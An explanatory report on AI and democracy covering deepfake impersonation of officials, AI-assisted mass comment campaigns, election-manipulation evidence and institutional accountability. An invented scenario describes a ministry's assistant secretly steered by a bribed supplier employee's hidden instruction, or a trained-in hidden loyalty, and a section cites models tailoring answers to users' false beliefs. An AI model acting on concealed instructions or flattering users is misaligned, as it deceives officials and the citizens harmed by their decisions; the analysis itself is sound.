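There is good evidence that officials use chatbots and that the advice they get can change for reasons they would not expect, but none that anyone has used this to change a policy. The AlgorithmWatch tests involved no officials. In an earlier budgeting experiment, biased assistants influenced "mayors" who were ordinary Americans playing a role. None of these experiments traced a hostile party's interference through an official's assistant to a real decision.

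### Impostors in officials' phones

Strangers have reached officials by imitating their colleagues. In 2024 the US senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. According to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*, Cardin became suspicious when the man asked about the coming election and whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. He ended the call, and the State Department later told him that it had been a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person.

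In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior American officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were themselves current or former officials. The impostors tried to build rapport before getting into the targets' personal accounts. CyberScoop reported that by December the FBI had found evidence of such activity going back to 2023. The impostors moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging app and discussed current events or asked about US policy, according to National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025).

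An impostor posed as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. Senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls from someone who seemed to have obtained the contacts in Wiles's personal phone, SecurityWeek reports. Some heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated. The messages did not come from her number, which gave the targets a clue, but a person who has your private number seems likely to be someone you know. FBI officials reportedly told the White House that they did not suspect a foreign country, and investigators were still trying to work out the impostor's purpose (Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*).

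In mid-June 2025, somebody impersonating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. According to a State Department cable quoted in Hansler's *Someone using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio contacted at least five people*, the aim was "gaining access to information or accounts".

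That aim is closer to espionage or fraud than to influencing policy, but one can lead to the other. Someone who learns what a foreign minister privately thinks about a negotiation can use it in the next round. Someone who takes over a minister's real account can send instructions without using a suspicious number. An impostor could also influence a decision directly by telling a foreign minister that Washington had dropped a demand or would welcome a concession. Reports of the Rubio case mention no such attempt.

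Another case involving Wiles emerged in August 2026. According to AP's *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026), Andy Burnham, who had been Britain's prime minister for less than a month, thought he was messaging Wiles before he became suspicious and stopped. In NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*, a White House official confirmed the incident, and a person briefed on it said the "few messages" were "of no significance". The British embassy in Washington was still worried enough to raise it with the White House, according to Ronald's *British PM Andy Burnham exchanged messages with someone impersonating Trump’s chief*.

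AP does not say whether Burnham's impostor used AI, and a person can type a few messages without it. AI matters more when the target wants to hear a voice or see a face, because these used to be ways of checking who had sent a text. Cardin saw a familiar face and grew suspicious because the questions were strange, but a more patient impostor might have asked less suspicious ones.

Impersonation may be more effective than it appears from these cases. They became known partly because Cardin and Burnham both noticed the deception, and an official who never realised he had spoken to an impostor would not report it.

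### Letters from the public

An official who receives a letter from a resident usually cannot tell whether the resident wrote it. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote others. Kreps and Kriner reported in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) that legislators replied to the AI's emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students'. A reply shows that an office thought the email worth answering, but it does not show that the email changed a vote. GPT-3 was very weak by today's standards, so any difference in quality has probably disappeared.

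The best-known recent case of mass comments to a regulator concerned gas heaters in southern California. The proposed rules would have charged manufacturers fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set targets for electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten.

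The Los Angeles Times found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which carries the investigation, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

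The evidence does not fully support that headline. Takemura reports that Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, does not believe the denial, and no published evidence settles the matter.

Some of the comments were odd. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from the same CiviClick email address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about it.

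Three disowned comments out of five are weak evidence about the other 20,000. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of disowned comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably was not random, because someone who has just learned that a stranger used her name may be more likely to reply than someone who clicked "send" months ago and forgot about it. The agency said it could not draw a firm conclusion.

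The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Planning Magazine later described them as "ultimately swaying" the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide", though a consultant has an interest in claiming success. The board was under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Many of the roughly 250 people who joined the board's meeting objected to the cost of the rules. Nithya Raman, the city councillor on Mia Taylor's ballot for mayor, sat on the board and argued for them.

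### How lawful letters can mislead

Even if all 20,000 comments came from real residents who opposed the rules, agreed to send a message and had every right to do so, the total could give the board a false picture of what residents wanted.

Clevinger said that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people from the company's database of "advocates". If so, the 20,000 who sent a message were about 4% of those contacted. The board did not hear from the other 96%, some of whom may have supported the rules. It also could not tell how the company had chosen whom to contact. An honest letter campaign could produce 20,000 objections to a rule even if an honest survey found that most residents favoured it.

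AI makes such a campaign harder to recognise. Officials have long received form letters, but the identical wording at least shows that somebody organised the senders. CiviClick advertises AI assistance that can produce a custom letter for each person instead. If 20,000 people each press a button and get a different letter, the results look as if 20,000 people each wrote their own. Every letter may express its sender's real opinion but, as with an AI swarm, the variety falsely suggests that the senders acted independently.

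There are good reasons to let people use this help. A tenant who struggles with written English may have a strong case against a fee on heaters, and an AI draft could get it a proper hearing. If an agency ignored AI-assisted letters, it would miss her objection along with the mass-produced ones. The agency can avoid some of the problem by weighing arguments instead of counting letters, since an argument about the cost of rewiring a house is as good in one letter as in 20,000. But elected board members also want to know how many people care, which is what a campaign can distort most easily.

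A letter sent in someone's name without permission is itself false. Campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate whether anyone had committed fraud. State lawmakers joined the call in March 2026, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). An "astroturf" campaign imitates a grassroots movement.

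Similar complaints have come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people said they had never sent the comments against air-quality rules that carried their names. The comments were part of a campaign run by Speak4, another firm that advertises its use of AI, though it is unclear whether AI wrote them. In North Carolina, CiviClick faces questions over mass emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to emails that appeared to come from constituents, and discovered the problem only when the constituents wrote back that they did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

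## Has AI manipulation changed the result of an election?

No published evidence shows that AI manipulation has changed who won an election. Some researchers think AI is unlikely to do so soon, because political campaigns of every kind have trouble changing votes. They are probably right about most national elections. Their argument is weaker for very close races and for local contests that few voters know much about, where a small effect could decide the result and nobody is likely to measure it.

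### What would count as proof

To prove that manipulation changed a result, investigators would need to know how many voters it reached, how many of those voted differently because of it, and whether that was enough to account for the winner's margin. They would also need evidence that someone had acted deliberately.

In 2020, for example, Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. Suppose a steered assistant had discussed the race with one voter in 20, and 3% of them had switched from Biden to Donald Trump. Each of those 7,500 switches would have taken a vote from Biden and given it to Trump, so Biden's lead would have shrunk by 15,000 and he would have lost the state. If he had been winning by 5 percentage points, or 250,000 votes, the same operation would not have changed the result.

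The number of voters reached is hard to establish because public counters only record views. Fake videos of Marine Le Pen's supposed nieces had more than 2 million views during France's 2024 election campaign, but one person can watch a video several times, and some viewers could not vote in France. Company records are better evidence, and those for the New Hampshire robocall showed well under half as many calls as people had assumed. When voters talk privately to an AI assistant, only the company that runs it has such records.

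It is even harder to measure how a fake affected the votes of the people who saw it. Ballots are secret, and nobody can choose at random which voters will see a fake that circulates during a real election. Comparing people who saw it with people who didn't does little to help, because someone who follows a party's accounts sees more attacks on its opponents and was already likely to vote for it.

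Even a well-designed experiment can miss an effect large enough to decide a close race unless its sample is very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in a candidate's share of an evenly split vote, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups. To detect a change of a quarter of a point, roughly Biden's margin in Georgia in 2020, they would need 16 times as many.

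Officials publish the actual margin, but to tell whether manipulation changed the result, investigators also need to estimate what the margin would have been without it. That estimate is uncertain because many other things influenced votes at the same time, perhaps including a rival's manipulation in the opposite direction.

### The elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected AI to disrupt them. People did use AI in these elections. Indian parties campaigned with AI imitations of dead politicians, and South Korea recorded 129 deepfake violations of its election laws in two weeks. In Ghana, at least 171 fake accounts promoted the governing New Patriotic Party with posts that ChatGPT had very probably written, but the party lost heavily.

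*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence from these elections and concluded that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, had mattered much more than AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* suggests one reason is that AI makes false material cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute. A fake video of Trump endorsing South Africa's uMkhonto weSizwe party had more than 158,000 views. Even if every view had come from a different voter, the video would have reached only about 0.6% of the country's more than 27 million registered voters.

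This is good evidence against the largest effects people predicted, but weaker evidence about small ones, because hardly anyone measured whether these fakes changed votes.

### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election partly because of AI. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had given little chance, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court ruled that voters had been manipulated through the undisclosed use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, and that the campaign had undeclared funding.

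Intelligence documents that Romania's president had declassified two days earlier described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote. They also described payments of about $381,000 from one TikTok user to others who promoted Georgescu.

There was much less evidence about AI. The court did not identify an AI-made video or an AI-run account. People can run coordinated accounts by hand or with simple software, and influencers can take money to praise a candidate without using AI. TikTok's recommendation system is AI in a broad sense, and this may be part of what the court meant. But recommending videos because they are popular is different from generating them or running fake accounts that like them.

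The court also did not estimate how many votes had changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so the campaign could have put him in the runoff only by winning him at least that many. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so a far smaller operation could have decided whom he would face.

### From 2025 to the US midterms

Karol Nawrocki won Poland's presidential runoff in June 2025 with 50.9% of the vote, a result close enough for modest persuasion to matter. Lin and colleagues' chatbots changed Polish participants' preferences in paid conversations, but there is no sign that large numbers of Poles had similar conversations with a steered assistant before voting.

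A case in Buenos Aires came closer to meeting the test. On the eve of the city's legislative election in May 2025, a fake video showed the former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's candidates in favour of President Javier Milei's. Milei's party came first by less than three points, and Macri's came third with about 16%. Macri supporters who believed the video had a reason to switch to the winning party. But Macri denounced it, and nobody knows how many voters believed it. The election also distributed seats in proportion to votes, so coming first mattered less than it would have in a presidential race.

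The US midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first American elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 of them, worth more than $137 million, and called this "almost certainly" too low. In the 2024 cycle, such advertisements were worth about $50,000. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports these figures and describes several of the advertisements, including one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

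Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the advertisements, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The Republicans then lost badly. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

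The title of Javaid's article overstates the result. The AI-made advertisements did not prevent the party's losses, but without them it might have lost by more, or by less if some of them put voters off. The $187 million is also a poor measure of manipulation. Campaigns spent it on showing the advertisements, and might have spent much of it anyway on advertisements made without AI. Some of the advertisements it paid for may also not have been deceptive, since using AI to make an advertisement does not by itself deceive anyone.

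### The case for scepticism

Simon and Altay did not need the 2024 results to doubt the predictions, because decades of research on campaigns had already made them sceptical. Voters are not blank slates. Many acquire a party loyalty early in life and interpret what they hear through it, and their social ties and economic circumstances also affect how they vote. American campaigns and their supporters spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 cycle trying to overcome or exploit these habits, and field experiments suggest that such efforts usually achieve little:

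- Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on advertising and personal contact by campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero, and nine further experiments of their own also averaged zero.
- Researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout or on what people thought of the candidates.
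- Another campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. It caused only small changes in who turned out to vote.

Simon and Altay also dispute the idea that people are gullible. They cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and more often doubt true stories than believe false ones.

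In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots can be persuasive when researchers pay people to talk to them. Outside experiments, he expects people to discount or avoid chatbots that tell them things they dislike, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. He sees a precedent in the claims that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm, swung the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum with personally targeted messages. Later research largely discredited those claims.

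Governments can stop people from registering to vote, intimidate election officials and attack journalists without changing anyone's mind. Simon and Altay worry that attention to AI distracts from these abuses, and Simon calls AI's persuasive power "frankly the least of anyone's problems" when elected leaders can break the law with impunity.

The field experiments are the strongest evidence for this case because they studied real voters and, in some experiments, real votes. Kalla also worked on the newer experiments that found chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertisements, and on the eight-week test by Velez and colleagues that found hidden persuasion had little effect. These results are compatible because a message can persuade people who pay attention to it and still change few votes in a campaign.

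But the field experiments mostly tested messages that voters had not asked for, such as advertisements, whereas an AI assistant answers questions that voters choose to ask. The estimate of zero also applies to general elections, where most voters can learn what they want to know from party labels. It is much weaker evidence about ballot measures, or about judicial races in which the ballot doesn't list the candidates' parties.

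### How often people ask assistants about politics

If people avoid politics when they use assistants, a steered assistant will have few chances to influence them. Most of the evidence on how often people discuss politics with assistants comes from Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave figures for Election Day. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, by Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and democracy, used data that Anthropic had released for April and May.

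| Period in 2026 | Type of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| One week in late September | Touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| One week in late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| One week in late September | Asking whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | About 10% |
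| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

The September figures support the sceptics. Requests for a voting recommendation made up one conversation in 10,000, so the estimate is based on about 25 conversations at most. In the spring, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and most of the rest produced explanations or analysis.

However, the share of conversations on a subject can differ from the share of users who raise it. If everyone who uses an assistant had 500 conversations a year and asked it once how to vote, those requests would make up only 0.2% of conversations. A reader commenting on Free Systems raised the opposite problem, that one enthusiast can start many conversations on the same subject.

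Surveys of people give a much larger figure. In one, 8% of American adults told Pew that they were using chatbots for election information, and 40% of those users wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*). That is about 3% of all adults, or some 8 million people. The margin of error is wide, and a person can ask how to choose without asking for a candidate's name. Still, 8 million people could decide many elections if somebody could steer them all in one direction.

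Claude may also be unusual, since many people use it mainly for work. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that 5% to 18% of queries in datasets from Grok and ChatGPT were political. Like Anthropic, he found that people asked for facts much more often than for judgements.

People ask AI about politics most when they are about to vote, which is also when there is the least time for an answer's effect to fade or for a correction to reach them. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. The primaries raised the share of political conversations by about 20% in the first group, while the share barely changed in the second. The increase is probably genuine, because only two of 210 other subjects rose more in the states with primaries. From this, Free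 Systems predicted that politics would make up about 0.7% of conversations around the midterms. Anthropic found that the share about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in September, although this was one exceptional day and Anthropic counted conversations differently from Free Systems.

### How good are the replies?

The best-supported reply is that AI could more easily change the result of a local contest, where voters are more likely to ask it for advice and easier to persuade. Anthropic found that on Election Day, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide when their question was about a judicial race or a ballot measure. In the experiment on Massachusetts's psychedelics measure, chatbots arguing opposite sides also moved participants much further apart than they did in the presidential race. If 4,000 people vote in a county contest and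 the winner leads by 40 votes, the result reverses if 21 of the winner's voters switch to the other candidate. An assistant that had advised one in 20 voters would need to change the minds of about a tenth of them. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

National races can be close, as Georgia showed in 2020. Someone planning a fake robocall has to guess in advance where the race will be close, but the controller of a popular assistant would not, because a small bias in its answers would reach every close race in the country at once. This arithmetic makes the danger plausible, but there is no evidence that any controller has biased an assistant in this way.

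More Americans are using AI chatbots, which lets a manipulator reach more people but does not make each of them easier to persuade. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults have used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Xinhua describes a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information.

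The idea that effects build up over years has the least support. Velez and colleagues found that effects did not grow over eight weeks, and another study found that hundreds of advertisements over eight months had little effect. Neither study lasted long enough to settle the question, and nobody has followed voters who have relied on the same assistant since they were teenagers.

Critics of the sceptics also argue that some operations go undetected. This claim is impossible to disprove, but a recent case gives it some support. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories, which they tried to place with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes the researcher Darren Linvill as saying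 that legitimate outlets had published some of this work. Their editors had evidently not noticed the deception. OpenAI detected the operatives because they were using its product, and could not have done so if they had run an open model on their own computers.

The case does not show that the stories reached many readers or changed any votes. An undetected operation is much more plausible in a small contest than in a large one. An operation large enough to swing most national elections would probably leave traces, such as an unexplained shift in the polls, but a county judge's race can turn on a few dozen votes, and usually nobody polls it.

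## How does abused trust weaken institutions and accountability?

Abused trust can damage institutions even if it changes no election result. A minister can act on advice that somebody has secretly slanted, and a politician caught on tape can escape blame by calling the tape a fake. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways AI can make institutions fail. Four of them depend heavily on trust: beliefs that harden in private conversations, content that is easier to make than to check, model makers' values entering government through the software it buys, and authority that nobody can audit.

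The other three failures depend less on trust. Many people may describe problems in the same terms because they use similar models. Public offices may receive more letters and applications than their staff can read. Governments that need fewer workers and soldiers may have less reason to listen to citizens. The researchers argue that all seven failures are already visible to some degree. The conditions that could cause them are visible, but there is much less evidence of damage to institutions.

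### Beliefs that harden in private

A study of the 1940 US presidential election found that the media mostly strengthened views people already held, and later research has supported this finding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect AI assistants to do this more effectively than newspapers or television. An assistant can answer a person's particular doubts and, if it remembers earlier conversations, adapt to her more closely over time. If it has gone along with a false belief for months, a later fact-check has to compete with all those exchanges.

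They think this would become a problem for society only if people used assistants in place of sources that once exposed them to disagreement, long-term memory became common, and companies gained more from pleasing users than from correcting them. Some evidence supports parts of this account. In research they cite, a model became less accurate when users signalled that they believed misinformation. In another study, a model that had inferred a user's politics kept adjusting its vocabulary and framing, even on unrelated topics.

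The claim that people's beliefs harden as a result is still conjecture. In the best experiment so far, Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a mildly sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposing leanings closer together. But their participants had short conversations rather than months with an assistant that remembered them. Caution is also warranted because many people expected social media to trap users in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that these concerns were overstated.

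### Content that costs less to make than to check

The fake Biden recording in New Hampshire cost very little to make, but tracing it took an investigation across several states. In March 2022, somebody posted a crude fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, calling for surrender. People quickly exposed it, but the Ukrainian government still had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of the invasion. The video predates today's widely available AI tools, so it illustrates the imbalance between the effort of making a fake and the effort of responding to it, but not how much AI has worsened that imbalance.

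To correct a false story, somebody has to find its versions, trace where they came from, establish the facts and get the correction to the people who saw the story. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that journalists and officials must also spend time checking plausible material that turns out to be true. Most people cannot do this checking themselves, so they trust others to do it. If the checkers fall behind, people may rely on worse signals, such as how many accounts repeat a claim.

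Nobody has shown that AI has pushed checkers past this point in general. The sceptics' evidence from recent elections suggests that most fakes reach few people, and those that nobody sees don't need correcting. But fact-checkers can't know in advance which fakes will spread. Checkers can also get faster. During the Covid pandemic, some public agencies answered hoaxes within minutes by publishing accurate, funny material.

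### Values that arrive with the software

AI companies write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that set out how their models should behave, such as which requests to refuse and which views to treat as legitimate. A government that buys a model also gets these choices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows that somebody is putting pressure on it, but a civil servant may not notice when an assistant frames a question about policing or welfare the way its maker would.

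This can happen when a model works as its maker intended. The researchers cite work finding that models reflect the ideological commitments of their creators, and governments use such models. It is unknown whether these values have changed any public decision. Governments can also shape the values of models, as the Trump administration's pressure on AI companies showed.

Officials can read an AI company's published constitution and decide whether they accept it, so publishing one does not in itself weaponise trust. It would if the company concealed some of its aims. Such concealment is more dangerous when a government depends on the supplier, because it may be unable to leave quickly after discovering a problem. The government may depend on one company for the model, another for the cloud computers that run it, and a few countries for the chips in those computers.

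Governments can reduce this dependence by writing their own instructions for a commercial model, training it further, or running an open model on their own computers. But they still need chips, and commercial suppliers offer support and guarantees that adapted open models usually lack. Someone must also decide whose values the adapted model should have. The risk is therefore greatest for governments without the technical staff to change a model or a political process for deciding how.

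### Authority that nobody can audit

People can challenge an official decision only if they can find out how officials reached it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI makes this harder because several problems occur together. A model can explain its answer, but researchers have found that its explanation does not always match how it produced the answer. A court can question an official under oath and compare her testimony with her emails, but no one has a reliable way to confirm that a model's stated reasons were its real ones. An AI system can also make millions of decisions, far more than appeal bodies can review one by one. Trade secrecy or a contract may also stop investigators from examining the model.

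There is good evidence for each separate obstacle, but the claim that they will together overwhelm courts and auditors is a prediction. Older software for credit scoring, hiring and policing had already hidden the reasons for important decisions, and human officials can be opaque too, for instance when a caseworker follows a hunch and writes nothing down. Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Trustworthy AI with Democracy*, reviewed more than 100 publications and found opacity among the recurring concerns. Their review is evidence of how widely scholars share the worry, but it doesn't measure how often opaque systems have caused an appeal to fail.

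### An appeal against a steered decision

This example is invented, because no published case documents every step from a steered assistant to a harmed citizen. A ministry is deciding whether to assess people for a disability allowance by video call instead of visiting them at home. A firm that sells video assessments bribes an employee of the company that supplies the ministry's assistant, and the employee adds a hidden instruction to favour video assessments.

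An official asks the assistant to summarise 60 studies. Every sentence of the summary is accurate, but four paragraphs cover studies in which video calls worked well, and only half a line covers studies in which they missed people whose condition changes from day to day. The official checks five references, finds them genuine and sends a two-page note to the minister, who approves the change. Some months later Helen, who has multiple sclerosis, has her video call on a good day. She loses her allowance and appeals.

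| Step | Who knew of the steering? | Who could have found out? | What record exists? | Who can be sanctioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee adds the instruction | The employee and the firm that bribed him | The supplier, if a second person reviews such changes | The supplier's log of changes, if it keeps one | The employee, the firm and perhaps the supplier |
| The official writes the note | Nobody in the ministry | The official, by reading the studies that the summary passed over | The note, and the conversation if she saved it | The official, although she did some checking |
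| The minister approves the change | Nobody in the ministry | The minister, by asking how the official had prepared the note and ordering a second summary | The signed note | The minister, by parliament and voters |
| An assessor refuses the allowance | Nobody in the ministry | Hardly anyone, because the assessor sees only the new rule | The decision letter and any recording of the call | Nobody, if the assessor applied the rule correctly |
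| Helen appeals | Nobody at the hearing | A court, if it can make the supplier hand over its log | The court's judgment | Nobody new, unless the court learns of the instruction |

Helen's appeal may fail at once if the tribunal asks only whether the assessor followed the rule, because he did. To challenge the rule itself, she has to find out how the ministry made it. The ministry can honestly give her the note and the list of studies, but if it treats chatbot conversations as private, as German ministries appear to have done, she may never learn that an assistant was involved. If she does get the conversation, she will see the official's question and the assistant's answer, but not the hidden instruction, which only the supplier has. Even with the instruction, she would struggle to prove that the minister would have rejected the change after reading a balanced summary.

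The minister still appears accountable. He answers questions in parliament, gives the reasons he believes and may lose his job if the policy goes badly. But parliament is examining the wrong reasons, and if voters remove him, the instruction will remain in place for his successor.

A bribed human adviser could have done the same harm and might also have escaped detection. In one respect, software could make Helen's case easier, because it can leave a better record than a private conversation. If the supplier kept every version of its instructions and the ministry kept every conversation, an investigator could repeat the official's request with and without the hidden instruction and compare the summaries. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies keep such records by default. The comparison would be much harder if the employee had trained a hidden loyalty into the model,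 since there would be no instruction to remove.

### The liar's dividend

When people can believe that real evidence was made by AI, a guilty person can gain an advantage by denying that the evidence is real. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend* explains their theory that as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become, they find it easier to believe a false claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake.

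*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving one of four politicians or, in two of the experiments, watched it on video. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story or video fake, while others saw no reply. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

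Politicians gained support by falsely claiming that written reports about them were fake. Support rose by 0.17 standard deviations when the claims stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when they blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply from the politician said they would not support them, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party. The politicians also did better by calling the reports fake than by apologising.

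The claims failed against video in three of four tests. The exception was the reply that blamed opponents, tested just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong.

These results fit poorly with the theory that AI creates the liar's dividend. AI should make it more believable to call a real video a deepfake, but that lie mostly did not work. The lie that worked was calling a newspaper story fake, which politicians could do long before AI. However, the experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, when convincing AI video was much rarer, and 22% of participants in the first one had never heard of deepfakes.

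A later and much smaller experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability at about 3.0 out of 7 after the apology and 4.2 after the false claim. Those who read the false claim were also more inclined to think that somebody had manipulated the video.

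Comparing the lie with an apology probably exaggerates what the lie gained, because a politician who apologises also admits the offence. The researchers estimate that doubts about the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap, or about a sixth. Some of the rest may have arisen because participants penalised the politician for confessing. Comparing the lie with silence, as Schiff and colleagues did, would have been a better test of whether it helps. The German participants also knew little about these politicians, whereas the Americans in the earlier experiments found half the videos somewhat familiar, which may have made those videos harder to deny.

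Outside experiments, the tactic can fail. Ardol, a Sudanese politician, dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated, writing that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that most people who replied rejected his claim because they thought the recording had too many inside jokes and too much local jargon to be AI-generated. People who comment on a politician's post may not be representative of the wider public, and those clues will be less useful as AI systems get better at imitating local speech.

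Fact-checking can also help. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support* (2024), a summary of the American research, reports another experiment in which fact-checking eliminated the liar's gains. But this only works if the audience believes the fact-checker.

Party loyalty is another reason people reject real evidence. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020. Participants were more likely to doubt a scandal if it reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence for it. A politician may therefore need only to give loyal supporters an excuse to dismiss the evidence, and can now claim that it was made with AI.

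False claims that real media are fake can hurt governments as well as protect them. According to Schiff and colleagues, an unsuccessful military coup in Gabon was provoked partly by an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake.

### Do fakes and warnings lower trust in everything?

If politicians keep calling real evidence fake, people might stop trusting the media altogether. Neither the American nor the German experiments found that a single false claim had this effect. Trust may have had little room to fall among the Americans, since only 23% to 33% of those who saw no such claim said they trusted the media. In Germany, people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but their distrust may have come first and made them quicker to suspect the video.

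Warnings about AI have a clearer effect. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warned participants got no better at spotting manipulated videos and became more likely to think that real ones were fake. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found a similar effect with news when they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. These participants called more news items false, but were no better at telling true from false.

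When most news is true, indiscriminate suspicion leads people to reject more true stories than false ones. Suppose that 90 of the next 100 stories a voter sees are true and 10 are false. If a warning makes her reject one more story in every ten, true or false, she will reject nine more true stories and one more false one.

People who become more suspicious do not necessarily abandon good sources. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper, to test 17,199 of its readers. A randomly chosen half took a quiz on spotting AI-generated pictures and got 28% of the answers right. The other half were asked where news photographs were taken and got 88% right.

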